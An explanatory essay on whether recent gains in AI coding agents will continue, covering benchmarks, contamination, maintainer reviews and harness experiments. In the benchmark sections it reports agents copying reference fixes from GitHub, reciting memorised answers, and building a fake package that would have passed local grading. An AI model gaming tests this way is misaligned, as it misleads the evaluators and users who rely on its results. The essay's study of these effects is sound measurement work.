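# Do recent gains in AI coding agents justify expecting rapid progress to continue?

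## What is being claimed, and the terms it uses

An AI coding agent is a program that takes a request in ordinary language, such as a bug report, then reads, changes and tests code over many steps until it can return a finished change. It uses a large language model, a system trained on a great deal of text to produce more text. Ordinary software turns the model's output into actions, such as opening files and running commands. Two of the best-known agents are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both launched in the first half of 2025. By late 2026, some experienced programmers had stopped typing most of their code by hand.

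Coding agents improved so fast over that period that many people expect them to keep improving at least until it affects software developers' jobs. They are inferring this from a recent trend. Judging that inference requires knowing which part of an agent got better, and therefore how an agent works.

### How a coding agent fixes a bug

The model, taken alone, is a learned function from an input to an output, as *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines it. Text goes in and text comes out. It cannot open a file or run a test. The harness is the rest of the agent: Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, define it as everything except the model. Some writers call it a scaffold. (An "evaluation harness" is something else, a program that puts a whole agent through a set of test tasks.)

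Suppose a user reports that a calendar program crashes on 29 February. The harness assembles a prompt containing the bug report, standing instructions and a list of the available tools, and sends it to the model. The model outputs a request to search the project for code that handles dates. The harness runs the search, adds the results to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. The model then outputs a request for the contents of one file. Once the harness supplies them, the model writes an edit that replaces some lines with others, and the harness makes that change to the file on disk.

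Next the model outputs a request to run the tests, and the harness runs them. One test fails because the new code treats every fourth year as a leap year, and 2100 is not one. The harness adds the error message to the prompt. The model generates a second edit and another test request from the updated prompt, and this time the tests pass. The model then outputs a description of the fix, and the harness stops because this message contains no tool request.

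This cycle of model output, tool run, added result and new model output is called the agent loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's agent in these terms, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists nearly the same steps for a request to fix failing tests. The model determines where to look, what to change and when to finish, while the harness controls what information reaches the model and which of its requests take effect.

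A real case looks much the same. In January 2025 Anthropic published the log of an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working on a task from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. The harness was deliberately small, with one tool for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The model listed the project's files, wrote a short script that reproduced the bug, ran it, edited the source code and ran the script again. It submitted its fix after 12 steps, and the benchmark's hidden tests passed. Other tasks took more than 100 turns. The engineers found that the model sometimes got file locations wrong after moving to another folder, so they changed the editing tool to require the full path, which improved the agent without changing the model.

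The harness matters more on long jobs, because every search result and error message is added to the prompt and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the window fills up, the harness replaces the history with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in a session can disappear. Still, the smallest harness that Barbaste and colleagues examined has only about 100 lines of code and one tool, while Claude Code has 43 tools. Experiments that change the harness but keep the same model can measure how much the larger ones add.

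Reinforcement learning (RL) is training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. It is easiest when a computer can check success automatically, for example by running tests on code. Inference compute is the computation a model uses while working on a task, rather than during training. An agent uses more of it when it works longer, or when it makes several attempts and keeps the best.

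### The releases of late 2025

The current argument grew quickly after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reported that the model had outscored every human candidate on the company's two-hour hiring exam for performance engineers, though according to a footnote, the score came from selecting among several attempts. Anthropic also updated Claude Code that day. Its planning mode now asked questions before writing a plan that the user could edit, and a desktop version could run several sessions at once. OpenAI also released new coding models in November, and GPT-5.2 in December.

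Many developers described what followed as a step change. Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, called the November and December releases "the tipping point" (quoted in the trade publication LeadDev). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) gave a more careful account in a note of 4 January. He described models that improve by small increments until one increment "tips across an invisible capability line" and many harder problems become solvable at once. If he is right, users can notice a jump even though the underlying ability has improved only gradually.

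Developers disagree about what caused the jump. Willison (2026), in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, credits most of a year of reinforcement learning at OpenAI and Anthropic on models paired with the companies' own harnesses. Interconnects' *Claude Code Hits Different* notes that the improvement seemed to arrive weeks after the model did, and suggests that a small product change may have caused it. *November Inflection* (2026), a note on the software writer Martin Fowler's site, adds that the Christmas break gave people who had been too busy time to experiment. These are all personal accounts, which cannot distinguish the effect of a better model from that of a better harness or more time to experiment.

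The reports continued through 2026. Willison (2026), in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, identifies a second turning point in June and July, when models could work persistently through a problem once they had a goal and the right tools, and a third in the autumn, in 3D modelling and game development. Others remain unimpressed. Register Spill's *Joy & Curiosity #105* attributes much of the disagreement to how heavily people have used the newest models. Its author, who works at the coding-agent company Amp, expects the doubters to change their minds within months.

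### The inference as four claims

In February 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Shumer published a viral essay with one of the boldest versions of the extrapolation. He wrote that if AI "even kind of works" at a task today, it is almost certain to do that task near perfectly in six months. For *Sorry skeptics, AI really is changing the programming profession*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) interviewed more than a dozen programmers and managers to check Shumer's picture of the profession. He found large productivity gains but also a good deal of exaggeration, because people still had to settle the architecture, write detailed instructions and verify the code.

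A milder version of the extrapolation says only that progress will not stall before software jobs are affected. Even this needs four claims:

1. The gains are real, meaning that agents finish more useful work than they did, and do not merely score higher on tests or impress new users.
2. Their causes will persist. Whatever produced the improvement of 2025 and 2026 will go on producing it.
3. The distance left to job effects is short enough for continued progress to cover it before the causes give out.
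4. Crossing that distance changes jobs, so that employers respond to more capable agents by altering whom they hire, or how many people, or for what work.

A person can find each claim likely and still have reason to doubt that all four are true. If the gains are 80% likely to be real, and each later claim is 80% likely given the ones before it, the probability that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. These figures are only an illustration, and two things complicate the calculation. First, the shorter the distance, the less persistence the prediction needs. If agents are already good enough to change employment, the prediction could come true even if progress stopped. Second, job losses don't require all four claims to be true, since a company can dismiss people because its managers expect agents to improve, whether or not they do.

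The claim that the causes of recent gains will persist is the easiest to take for granted, because evidence that agents have improved feels like evidence that they will keep improving. Whether the causes persist depends largely on what improved. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) ask whether the bottleneck lies in the model, the harness or the fit between them. If developers spent 2025 removing flaws from poor harnesses, they may have few left to remove. Gains from more training may continue for as long as companies can pay for it and find suitable tasks.

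### One-off gains, growth rates and stalls

A one-off gain raises performance once and leaves the later growth rate unchanged. The file-path fix in Anthropic's editing tool is an example. Forecasts depend heavily on whether gains are one-off or continuing, and a year of data may not be enough to distinguish them.

Take the time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled human would need) that an agent completes at a stated success rate. If the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

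H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d).

Suppose, using invented figures, that the starting horizon H₀ is 60 minutes and the doubling time d is six months. The horizon then reaches 240 minutes after one year and 960 after two. If a better harness doubles the horizon at the start and changes nothing else, these figures become 480 and 1,920 minutes. If instead the harness stays the same and the doubling time falls to four months, the horizon is again 480 minutes after one year but 3,840 after two. Someone who knew only the original 60-minute horizon and the one-year figure could not tell which change had occurred.

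If the horizon doubles every d months, a one-off gain that multiplies it by k brings every later milestone forward by d × log₂ k months, which is six months here. This brings effects on jobs closer but gives no reason to expect faster growth afterwards. A smooth trend may itself consist of many one-off gains, in which case its future depends on whether engineers keep finding new ones.

A stall is a fall in the growth rate to less than half its recent trend, lasting at least a year. If the horizon has been doubling every four months, a stall begins when the doubling time rises above eight months. Growth can still be fast during a stall. At the eight-month threshold, the horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year, compared with eightfold before. The cutoff of one half is a convention, and requiring a complete halt would result in fewer stalls. The one-year condition keeps a slow quarter or a delayed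 release from counting as a stall, but it also means that nobody can confirm a stall until a year after it starts.

The definition also needs a measure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 essay on the writer Ramez Naam's site, argues that the length of tasks agents could handle in research work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from benchmarks imply. That period is too short to establish a stall, but it shows that growth can look fast on tasks that a computer grades and slow on messy ones, and employers pay for a lot of messy work.

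### Three ways for software jobs to be affected

The mildest meaning is that developers spend less time writing code and more time describing what they want and checking the results. This doesn't require anyone to lose a job. The programmers Lee interviewed said this change had begun by early 2026, so someone who predicts only this is predicting little that is new.

A second meaning is that junior hiring falls. If companies stop recruiting beginners but keep their existing employees, fewer people enter the profession, while total employment hardly changes for some time. The decline would be visible in payroll records or job advertisements broken down by age or experience, but not in a count of all developers.

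The strongest meaning is that the total number of people working as software developers falls across the whole economy. News about a single company cannot establish that. In February 2026 Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, announced more than 4,000 layoffs, 40% of the workforce, and cited AI tools as the reason. But the cuts were not limited to programmers, and other firms may have hired some of the people who left. Higher productivity does not establish a fall in total employment either. One manager told Lee that his team of 20 programmers had more than doubled its output in a year, measured in submitted code changes. Such a team could shrink by half if the employer wanted the same amount of software as before, but it could stay the same size if cheaper software led the employer to want twice as much.

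A forecaster who doesn't specify which meaning they intend can claim success if the mildest one comes true, even though readers had the strongest in mind. The choice of meaning also determines how much agents still need to improve. An agent that is useful under supervision is enough to change a programmer's daily work, but total employment would fall only if agents did so much of the work, so cheaply, that extra demand for software didn't absorb the people they displaced.

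### Which evidence bears on which claim

No single kind of evidence covers all four claims.

| Evidence | Claim it bears on most | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | The gains are real | Whether success on tidy, checkable tasks carries over to ordinary work |
| Experiments that change the harness and keep the model | The causes will persist, by showing where gains came from | How much improvement either part has left |
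| Trends in time horizons | The causes will persist | Why the trend held in the past |
| Records of agents' work inside AI companies | The gains are real; the distance is short | Whether other employers resemble AI companies |
| Figures on computing power, training methods and spending | The causes will persist | How much capability each further dollar buys |
| Studies of software output | The distance is short | What employers do with the extra output |
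| Employment data | Crossing the distance changes jobs | Whether AI or something else moved the numbers |

Developers' testimony is evidence about whether the gains are real and about "affected" in its mildest sense, but about little else. Forecasts are in a different category from everything in the table. A forecaster has usually looked at the same benchmarks and trends as everyone else, so ten forecasts that agree may all rest on a single body of evidence.

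## What rising scores on coding benchmarks show

People who say the gains are real usually cite benchmark scores first. A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks that a computer can grade, so researchers can give the same test to an agent from 2024 and one from 2026. On the best-known benchmarks, agents went from solving almost none of the tasks to solving almost all of them in about three years. They did get much better, but it is hard to say how much, because some of the tests were faulty and some of the answers were on the internet.

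### How SWE-bench grades a fix

SWE-bench takes its tasks from 12 projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report bugs. Each task starts from an issue (usually a bug report) that a programmer has already resolved with a pull request. A pull request is a proposed code change that the project's maintainers review before merging it into the main version. The agent receives the text of the issue and the project's files from before the fix, but not the tests used to check its solution.

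SWE-bench Verified grades each fix with hidden tests, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Some tests fail on the old code and pass only after a correct fix. Others already pass and must keep passing, which catches fixes that break something else. A fix must pass every test to get credit for the task.

Grading is cheap and repeatable because no person reads the agent's code. But the grade then depends entirely on the tests, and programmers wrote most of those to check one particular solution. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from the benchmark and kept 500 that seemed clear and fair, a subset called SWE-bench Verified.

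### From 2% to a plateau

In October 2023, the best model tested in the SWE-bench paper resolved 1.96% of the issues. In August 2024, OpenAI reported a score of 33.2% for GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified, which uses a different set of tasks with faulty ones removed. Removing faulty tasks raises any model's score, so the comparison somewhat overstates the progress.

By the second half of 2025, the record score on the best-known coding benchmark was in the seventies, and its rise had slowed. The record rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, even though that period included the November releases, which many developers described as a step change and the biggest improvement they had seen.

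OpenAI looked for the reason in the tasks themselves. From the 500 tasks, it picked 138 that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In one task, the issue describes a change that would let a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue. A correct solution that used any other name failed immediately. In another, the issue describes one bug in a mathematics library, but the tests check for three fixes because the original pull request had made all three.

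The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a model had trouble with. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports about 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. If agents could pass none of those, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the record was 80.9%. Flawed tasks therefore probably caused much of the plateau, which makes it poor evidence that agents had stopped improving.

### Answers from memory

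Agents passed some of the flawed tasks, which is suspicious. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned that the parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the software, which it had apparently learned in training.

OpenAI checked how far this contamination went by having GPT-5 question three other models about every task in 15-turn conversations. Each model could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the issue for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID. OpenAI concluded that gains on Verified increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training, and it stopped reporting the scores.

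Reciting a fix proves that a model has seen it, but not how many points the model gained as a result. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) treats these as separate questions and finds that Verified is broadly susceptible to contamination but has fewer confirmed incidents. Models name the right file more often on Verified than on other tasks, which is often cited as evidence of contamination. The paper suggests this may instead be because engineers selected Verified's issues for being well specified, which makes the right file easier to find.

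### The same story again, faster

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks, 731 of them in its public set. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported a second audit. Reviewers working with AI agents judged 200 of the tasks broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

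If 30% of the tasks are broken, an agent that solves every sound task scores about 70%, so at least ten of the 80.3 points must have come from broken tasks. Some broken tasks have weak tests that an incomplete fix can pass. Agents may also have looked up the answers.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) rebuilt SWE-Bench Pro in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. Their 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the tasks that automated audits had flagged. The team repaired 391 of the original 731 tasks and removed 89, so 480 (about 66%) had flaws. This is far more than OpenAI's 30%, partly because it includes small technical repairs. For 223 tasks, the team changed only the grading files. Whenever they edited an instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution had to solve the task from the new text alone.

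Some repairs showed that faulty tasks had made agents look less capable than they were. One task asks the agent to list the applications installed on a Mac. The hidden test required the name "Sample", but agents reasonably reported "Sample.app", and none of the earlier runs passed. After the team added an instruction to remove the ending, all five systems it compared solved the task. Of 27 tasks whose instructions the team repaired, 18 had not been solved by any earlier set-up, and all the frontier systems now solve 15.

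Closing off the internet had the opposite effect. One frontier model had copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the team blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 make up almost 16% of the benchmark. Results vary between runs, but chance should turn about as many failures into passes as passes into failures. In a rival repair that Dan and colleagues describe, blocking the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 failures into passes.

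Blocking the internet didn't stop every shortcut. Some agents that couldn't download a software package built a fake one. The fake would have passed if the team had graded the work on the agent's own machine, but the team applied each patch to a clean copy instead.

Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks, failing only four. The Hard split consists of 51 tasks that at least two of five model families had failed, and Opus 5 solves all but one of them (98.0%). On the full set, GPT-6 Astra reaches 96.9% and a small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, reaches 87.2%. The benchmark can therefore still separate cheap models from expensive ones, but it can no longer show whether the best models are improving.

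These models may still have memorised the fixes, which were public before the models were trained, and blocking network access would not prevent them from recalling those fixes. Benchmarks with tasks that engineers write from scratch largely avoid this problem. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), which introduces 100 such tasks, notes that the strongest agents' scores are already bunched near the top of earlier benchmarks of this kind. This suggests to me that memorisation explains only part of the rise.

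### A test with room left

Terminal-Bench 4.0, released in August 2026, is one of the harder tests still in use. Its 66 tasks put an agent at a computer's command line and cover software, machine learning, security and system operations, among other fields. The Terminal-Bench team gives agents up to eight hours per task. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, a results page from a company that supports the benchmark, lists these scores among others:

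| Model | Released | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 23.6% ±3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June 2026 | 37.3% ±3.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 53.9% ±3.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 58.2% ±2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | 64.8% ±3.1 |

Anthropic's best score on these tasks nearly tripled in four months. Scores improved much less over the next two months. In late November, Kimi K3.1 Pro led Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* at 67.2%, with Gemini 4 Carbon at 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 64.1%. Artificial Analysis runs its own tests, and a gap of two or three points between testers could easily be noise. Two months is also too short to establish a slowdown.

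Comparing scores across versions of the benchmark is even riskier. Claude Opus 5 scored 42.7% on version 3.0 and 53.9% on version 4.0. Between the two versions, the Terminal-Bench team fixed 19 tasks, adjusted the time and computing power available to agents, and removed eight tasks, two of them because every recent model solved them every time. GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2% on version 4.0, while Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports a score of 87.4% for it on the older version 2.1.

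Scores have more room to rise on Google's Android Bench, which tests building and converting phone apps. IT之家's *谷歌更新安卓 AI 开发基准榜单*, a Chinese news report from November 2026, gives GPT-6.1 Terra a pass rate of 28.7%. Kimi K3.1 Pro passed 24.0% of the 30 long tasks, yet on average it completed 82.3% of the work in each. Because scoring is all-or-nothing, nearly finished tasks count as failures. A small improvement in a later model could turn many of them into passes at once and make the pass rate jump, which would be an example of Willison's invisible capability line.

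### When people judge the patches

Code can pass the tests and still not be good enough for a project to accept. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, had four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 AI-written patches. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that they would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for their own inconsistency.

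The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that these projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. To adjust for this, METR divides each agent's acceptance rate by 68%, so an agent with a raw rate of 34% scores 50%. On this scale, the agents' acceptance rates were about 24 percentage points below their automatic scores. The maintainers rejected some patches for style, but others because they broke other code or didn't fix the bug.

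For a forecast, the trend in this gap matters more than its size. If acceptance by maintainers rises as fast as test scores, the benchmark still gives the right growth rate. METR estimated that acceptance was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When it counted only models that had led the field on release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is indistinguishable from zero. The agents also had just one attempt and no chance to respond to review, and the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The study is good evidence that test scores overstated usefulness at that time, but it doesn't show whether the gap has since closed.

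A benchmark task also ends when the tests pass, while real software has to keep changing. Orlanski describes results from SlopCodeBench, which adds requirements to a program in stages and makes the agent build on its own earlier code. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 passed the core tests at 53.8% of the stages but all tests at only 21.5%. In one program it wrote the same sorting routine four times, and a single function grew to 1,122 lines.

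Studies of merged code show more mixed results. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. Maintainers undid changes by OpenAI's Codex at about half the human rate and changes by the agent Devin at about 1.3 times that rate, while the rates for three other agents were no different from the human rate. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026), which covers 182 repositories, found that agent code needed more corrective work than human code and introduced more security weaknesses. These findings can both be true because a project can repair a faulty change without undoing it. Neither study assigned the work at random, so if developers give agents the easier jobs, the results make the agents look better than they are.

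A merge also doesn't prove that the code works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged changes in which agents claimed to make software faster. Eighteen improved performance, while nine showed no significant gain or made it worse. Of the 28 changes that came with tests, 17 had tests that also passed on the old, slow code, so those tests could not have confirmed the improvement.

Some newer benchmarks try to grade code quality directly. Artificial Analysis lists FrontierCode 2.0, which has 132 tasks and tests whether a maintainer would merge the change. Snorkel AI reports that Claude Opus 5.5 leads Senior SWE-bench with a "tasteful solve rate" of 39.3%. A rise on tests like these would be better evidence of progress in ordinary software work than another point on SWE-Bench Pro.

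### Reading the next steep climb

People who build benchmarks tend to leave out tasks that current agents already solve, because those tasks don't help distinguish between agents. The first scores on a new benchmark are therefore usually low, which makes them weak evidence that agents have hit a limit. When Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research tasks, appeared in August 2026, the best score was 30.0%. By October, Snorkel AI listed a score of 68.1% for GPT-6 Astra, though it didn't say which version of the test the score was for.

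A steep climb in scores doesn't show that progress is accelerating either, because scores also rise faster when a benchmark's tasks are similar in difficulty. Suppose, with invented figures, that agents can finish any task up to a certain length, measured by how long it would take a skilled person, and that this length doubles every four months. Agents would go from 0% to 100% in four months on a benchmark whose tasks take between one and two hours, but would need almost two years if the tasks ranged from ten minutes to ten hours. Measuring the length directly, as METR does with its own task suites, avoids this problem.

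Agents have come close to the maximum score on Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.1, so anyone who expects version 4.0 to stay difficult for years needs a reason to think it is different. These results are weaker evidence about work that has no automatic grader, which is much of what programmers do. The human fixes in METR's Verified sample changed about 17 lines on average, and every task came with a written issue and a definite end.

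The Mac application task in SWE-Bench Pro V2 is a small example of work that the scores don't measure. Its instruction omitted a requirement, and agents solved the task only once the requirement was added. An automated audit flagged the omission by comparing failed runs with the hidden tests. On an ordinary job there are no hidden tests to consult, so the programmer has to notice that a requirement is missing and find out what the customer wants. An agent can score 99% on well-described tasks and still leave most of that work to a person.

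## Experiments that change the harness and keep the model

The agents scored in the last section differ in both model and harness, so a higher score can come from a better model, a better harness or both. For example, when Dan and colleagues compared systems on SWE-Bench Pro V2, they ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, GPT-6 Astra in Codex, and Kimi K3 in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal open-source harness.

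Forecasters need to know how much of the recent gains came from the harness and how much from training, because engineers may run out of harness flaws to fix before training stops producing gains. Researchers can separate the two by running one model in several harnesses on the same tasks.

### Seven models in three harnesses

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested seven models in three harnesses that programmers use every day. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line and never shortens the session history. Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode add tools for reading and editing files, lengthy standing instructions, and automatic summaries when the history grows too long. The models ranged from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, small enough for Liu and Han to run themselves, to Claude Opus 5.5.

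The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, whose flaws matter less here because they are the same for every harness. In early attempts with internet access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the real fix in 312 of 439 cases. Liu and Han discarded those results and cut off internet access. They divided the usable tasks into a hard set of 45, which annotators had expected to take a programmer at least an hour, and a larger set of 447.

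Earlier comparisons had mostly lacked a rerun, a second run in which the model, the harness and the tasks all stay as they were. Models generate text partly at random, so an agent may fix a bug in one attempt and fail in the next. If two harnesses differ by three tasks, and two runs of a single harness also differ by three, the difference between the harnesses may be pure chance. Liu and Han reran every model, five of them in all three harnesses. On the hard set, the agents passed this many tasks out of 45, with commas separating a run from its reruns:

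| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | 11, 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 18 | 17, 14 (of 44) | 19 (of 43), 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 19 | 21, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 18, 18 | 22, 19 |
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 21, 24 | 23, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 24, 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 |

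No harness is consistently best. Averaged over the seven models, the largest gap between any two harnesses is 1.5 percentage points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The gaps between models are far bigger. The weakest model passed at most 15 tasks in any harness, while the strongest passed at least 36 in every one.

Four of the models also ran on the larger set, which gives twelve pairwise comparisons between harnesses. In eight, the difference was no more than 5 points in either direction, at 90% confidence. The other four all involve OpenCode with one of the two Qwen models. The average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent across the four models was 0.2 points, although Claude Code sends the model about 20 times as much fixed text with every step.

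Swapping the harness also changed about as many individual outcomes as running the same agent again. On the hard set, a typical rerun flipped 13% of tasks between pass and fail, and so did a typical harness swap. A model swap flipped 26%. If each harness had its own strengths, a harness that was the only one to solve a task in the first run should tend to be the only one to solve it in the second. Liu and Han checked this on the Qwen models and found 12 tasks on which a pair of harnesses disagreed in both runs. The same harness solved the task both times in five cases, and the other harness solved it the second time in seven.

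These experiments could easily miss a harness that adds two or three points to a particular model's score. Liu and Han calculate that a paired test with 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks would detect a difference of 5 points four times in five.

### The DeepSeek exception

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed 27 of the 45 hard tasks in both OpenCode runs, and 21 and then 20 in mini-SWE-agent. Its pass rate across both runs was 60% in OpenCode and 46% in mini-SWE-agent. Chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain all of this 14-point gap, since no rerun on the hard set changed a count by more than three tasks.

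Five of the other six models scored 2 to 7 points higher in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2 points higher in OpenCode. Someone who had tested only DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would have concluded that OpenCode was much better. On the larger set, that model's scores in the two harnesses differed by less than 2 points. The hard set has 21 such comparisons, and the largest of 21 noisy differences usually overstates the true one. Liu and Han still find that OpenCode's relative performance varies more across models than chance alone would normally produce, so some models probably do work better with particular harnesses.

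The choice of harness can distort measurements of progress. DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash to replace V4-Flash. In OpenCode, V4-Flash passed 19 tasks and V4.1-Flash passed 27. In mini-SWE-agent, V4-Flash passed 22, while V4.1-Flash passed 21 in one run and 20 in another. V4-Flash had only one run in each harness, so the comparison is rough, but a benchmark that used only one of these harnesses would have shown either a big improvement or none.

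### METR's test and two others

METR asked in February 2026 whether its plain harnesses were limiting models' performance. Its estimates of how long a task agents can complete come mostly from two harnesses it built, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. Many people assumed that Claude Code and Codex would do better because Anthropic and OpenAI had put so much work into them.

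METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. It checked how much the results depended on the choice of tasks by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the results and repeating the calculation on each. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so neither was clearly better. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so OpenAI's harness looked slightly worse, although the difference was not statistically significant. METR also gave Claude Code four times as many tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), in case it had been running out of them, and the result barely changed.

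*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports a smaller test of two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks, run once each. For a given model, pass rates differed between harnesses by 0 to 8 percentage points, and only the largest gap came close to statistical significance. But OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, which used the fewest.

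Vats and Golev acknowledge that part of that 40-fold gap may reflect differences in how each harness counts tokens. Liu and Han calculated costs from each vendor's price list. They found that the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest for some models, but three to four times as much for GLM-5.3-Flash. A task solved by that model cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, and the number of tasks it solved did not differ detectably.

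Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) in three harnesses on all 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2. The task accounted for 32% of the variance (a measure of how much the outcomes differed), the model for 2.7%, and the harness for 0.3%. The remaining 65% was almost all variation between individual attempts.

The model's share is about nine times the harness's, but that ratio may not hold for other agents. All three models solved between 84% and 98% of the tasks in every harness, and a study that included much weaker models would have given the model a larger share. Because each combination attempted each task only once, the 65% mixes luck with the effect of particular tasks suiting one model better than another. The gap between each model's best and worst harnesses is easier to interpret: 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and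 7.5 for Inkling.

Liu and Han report a similar result with a wider range of models. On the benchmark *Agents' Last Exam*, scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses with the model held fixed, and 16.8 points across twelve models with the harness held fixed. Most of those figures come from single runs.

### Why some harness effects look enormous

In several published results, however, the harness seems to matter a great deal. Most of these results have explanations that give little reason to expect continuing gains from harnesses.

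*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested the harness OpenClaw with the model GLM 5.1 on 350 bug reports, using two versions of the adapter, the software that connects a harness to a benchmark. The agent solved 19.3% of the bugs with a minimal adapter and 71.2% with a fuller one. (Liu and Han quote 19.1% and 73.4% for the same comparison.) The model was the same in both runs, and the difference came largely from whether the benchmark could apply the agent's patches to the project's files. With the minimal adapter, it could not apply 69.1% of the patches, and the agent solved about 62% of the remaining tasks. The fuller adapter took the changes directly from the files the agent had edited, and almost every patch could then be applied.

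Smaller faults of this kind turn up elsewhere. On *TestEvo-Bench*, where agents update a project's tests after its code has changed, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 77.5% in Claude Code and 66.1% in SWE-agent, an academic harness. *TestEvo-Bench* (2026) attributes the gap to harness failures, which occurred in 14.1% of the SWE-agent runs. OpenCode's worst result in Liu and Han's study, a deficit of 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, probably has a similar cause. Unlike Claude Code, OpenCode didn't prompt the model to continue when it reached the limit on the length of a single response. On the larger set, 34 OpenCode attempts ended that way, and 33 failed. Raising the limit recovered some of the lost tasks, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant.

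Fixing a fault like this can raise a score by 10 or even 50 points, but the gain can't be repeated once the benchmark can read every patch.

A good harness helps most when the model can take in very little text at once. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two versions of one harness on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with the model limited to a context window of 20,480 tokens. The first version kept the whole conversation unchanged. The second shortened old tool results as the window filled up and stepped in when the agent repeated itself or got stuck. The second version solved 72 tasks, compared with 43 for the first, and the same changes also helped three other models.

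That is a large improvement under unusual conditions. Claude Code's standing instructions and tool descriptions alone take up 16,600 tokens and would nearly fill such a window. The Qwen models in Liu and Han's study had windows of 131,000 tokens, but mini-SWE-agent still overflowed on 11 of the 45 hard tasks with Qwen3.8-27B because it never shortens the history. The other two harnesses solved only three of those 11 tasks, so most of the overflows happened on tasks the model was failing anyway.

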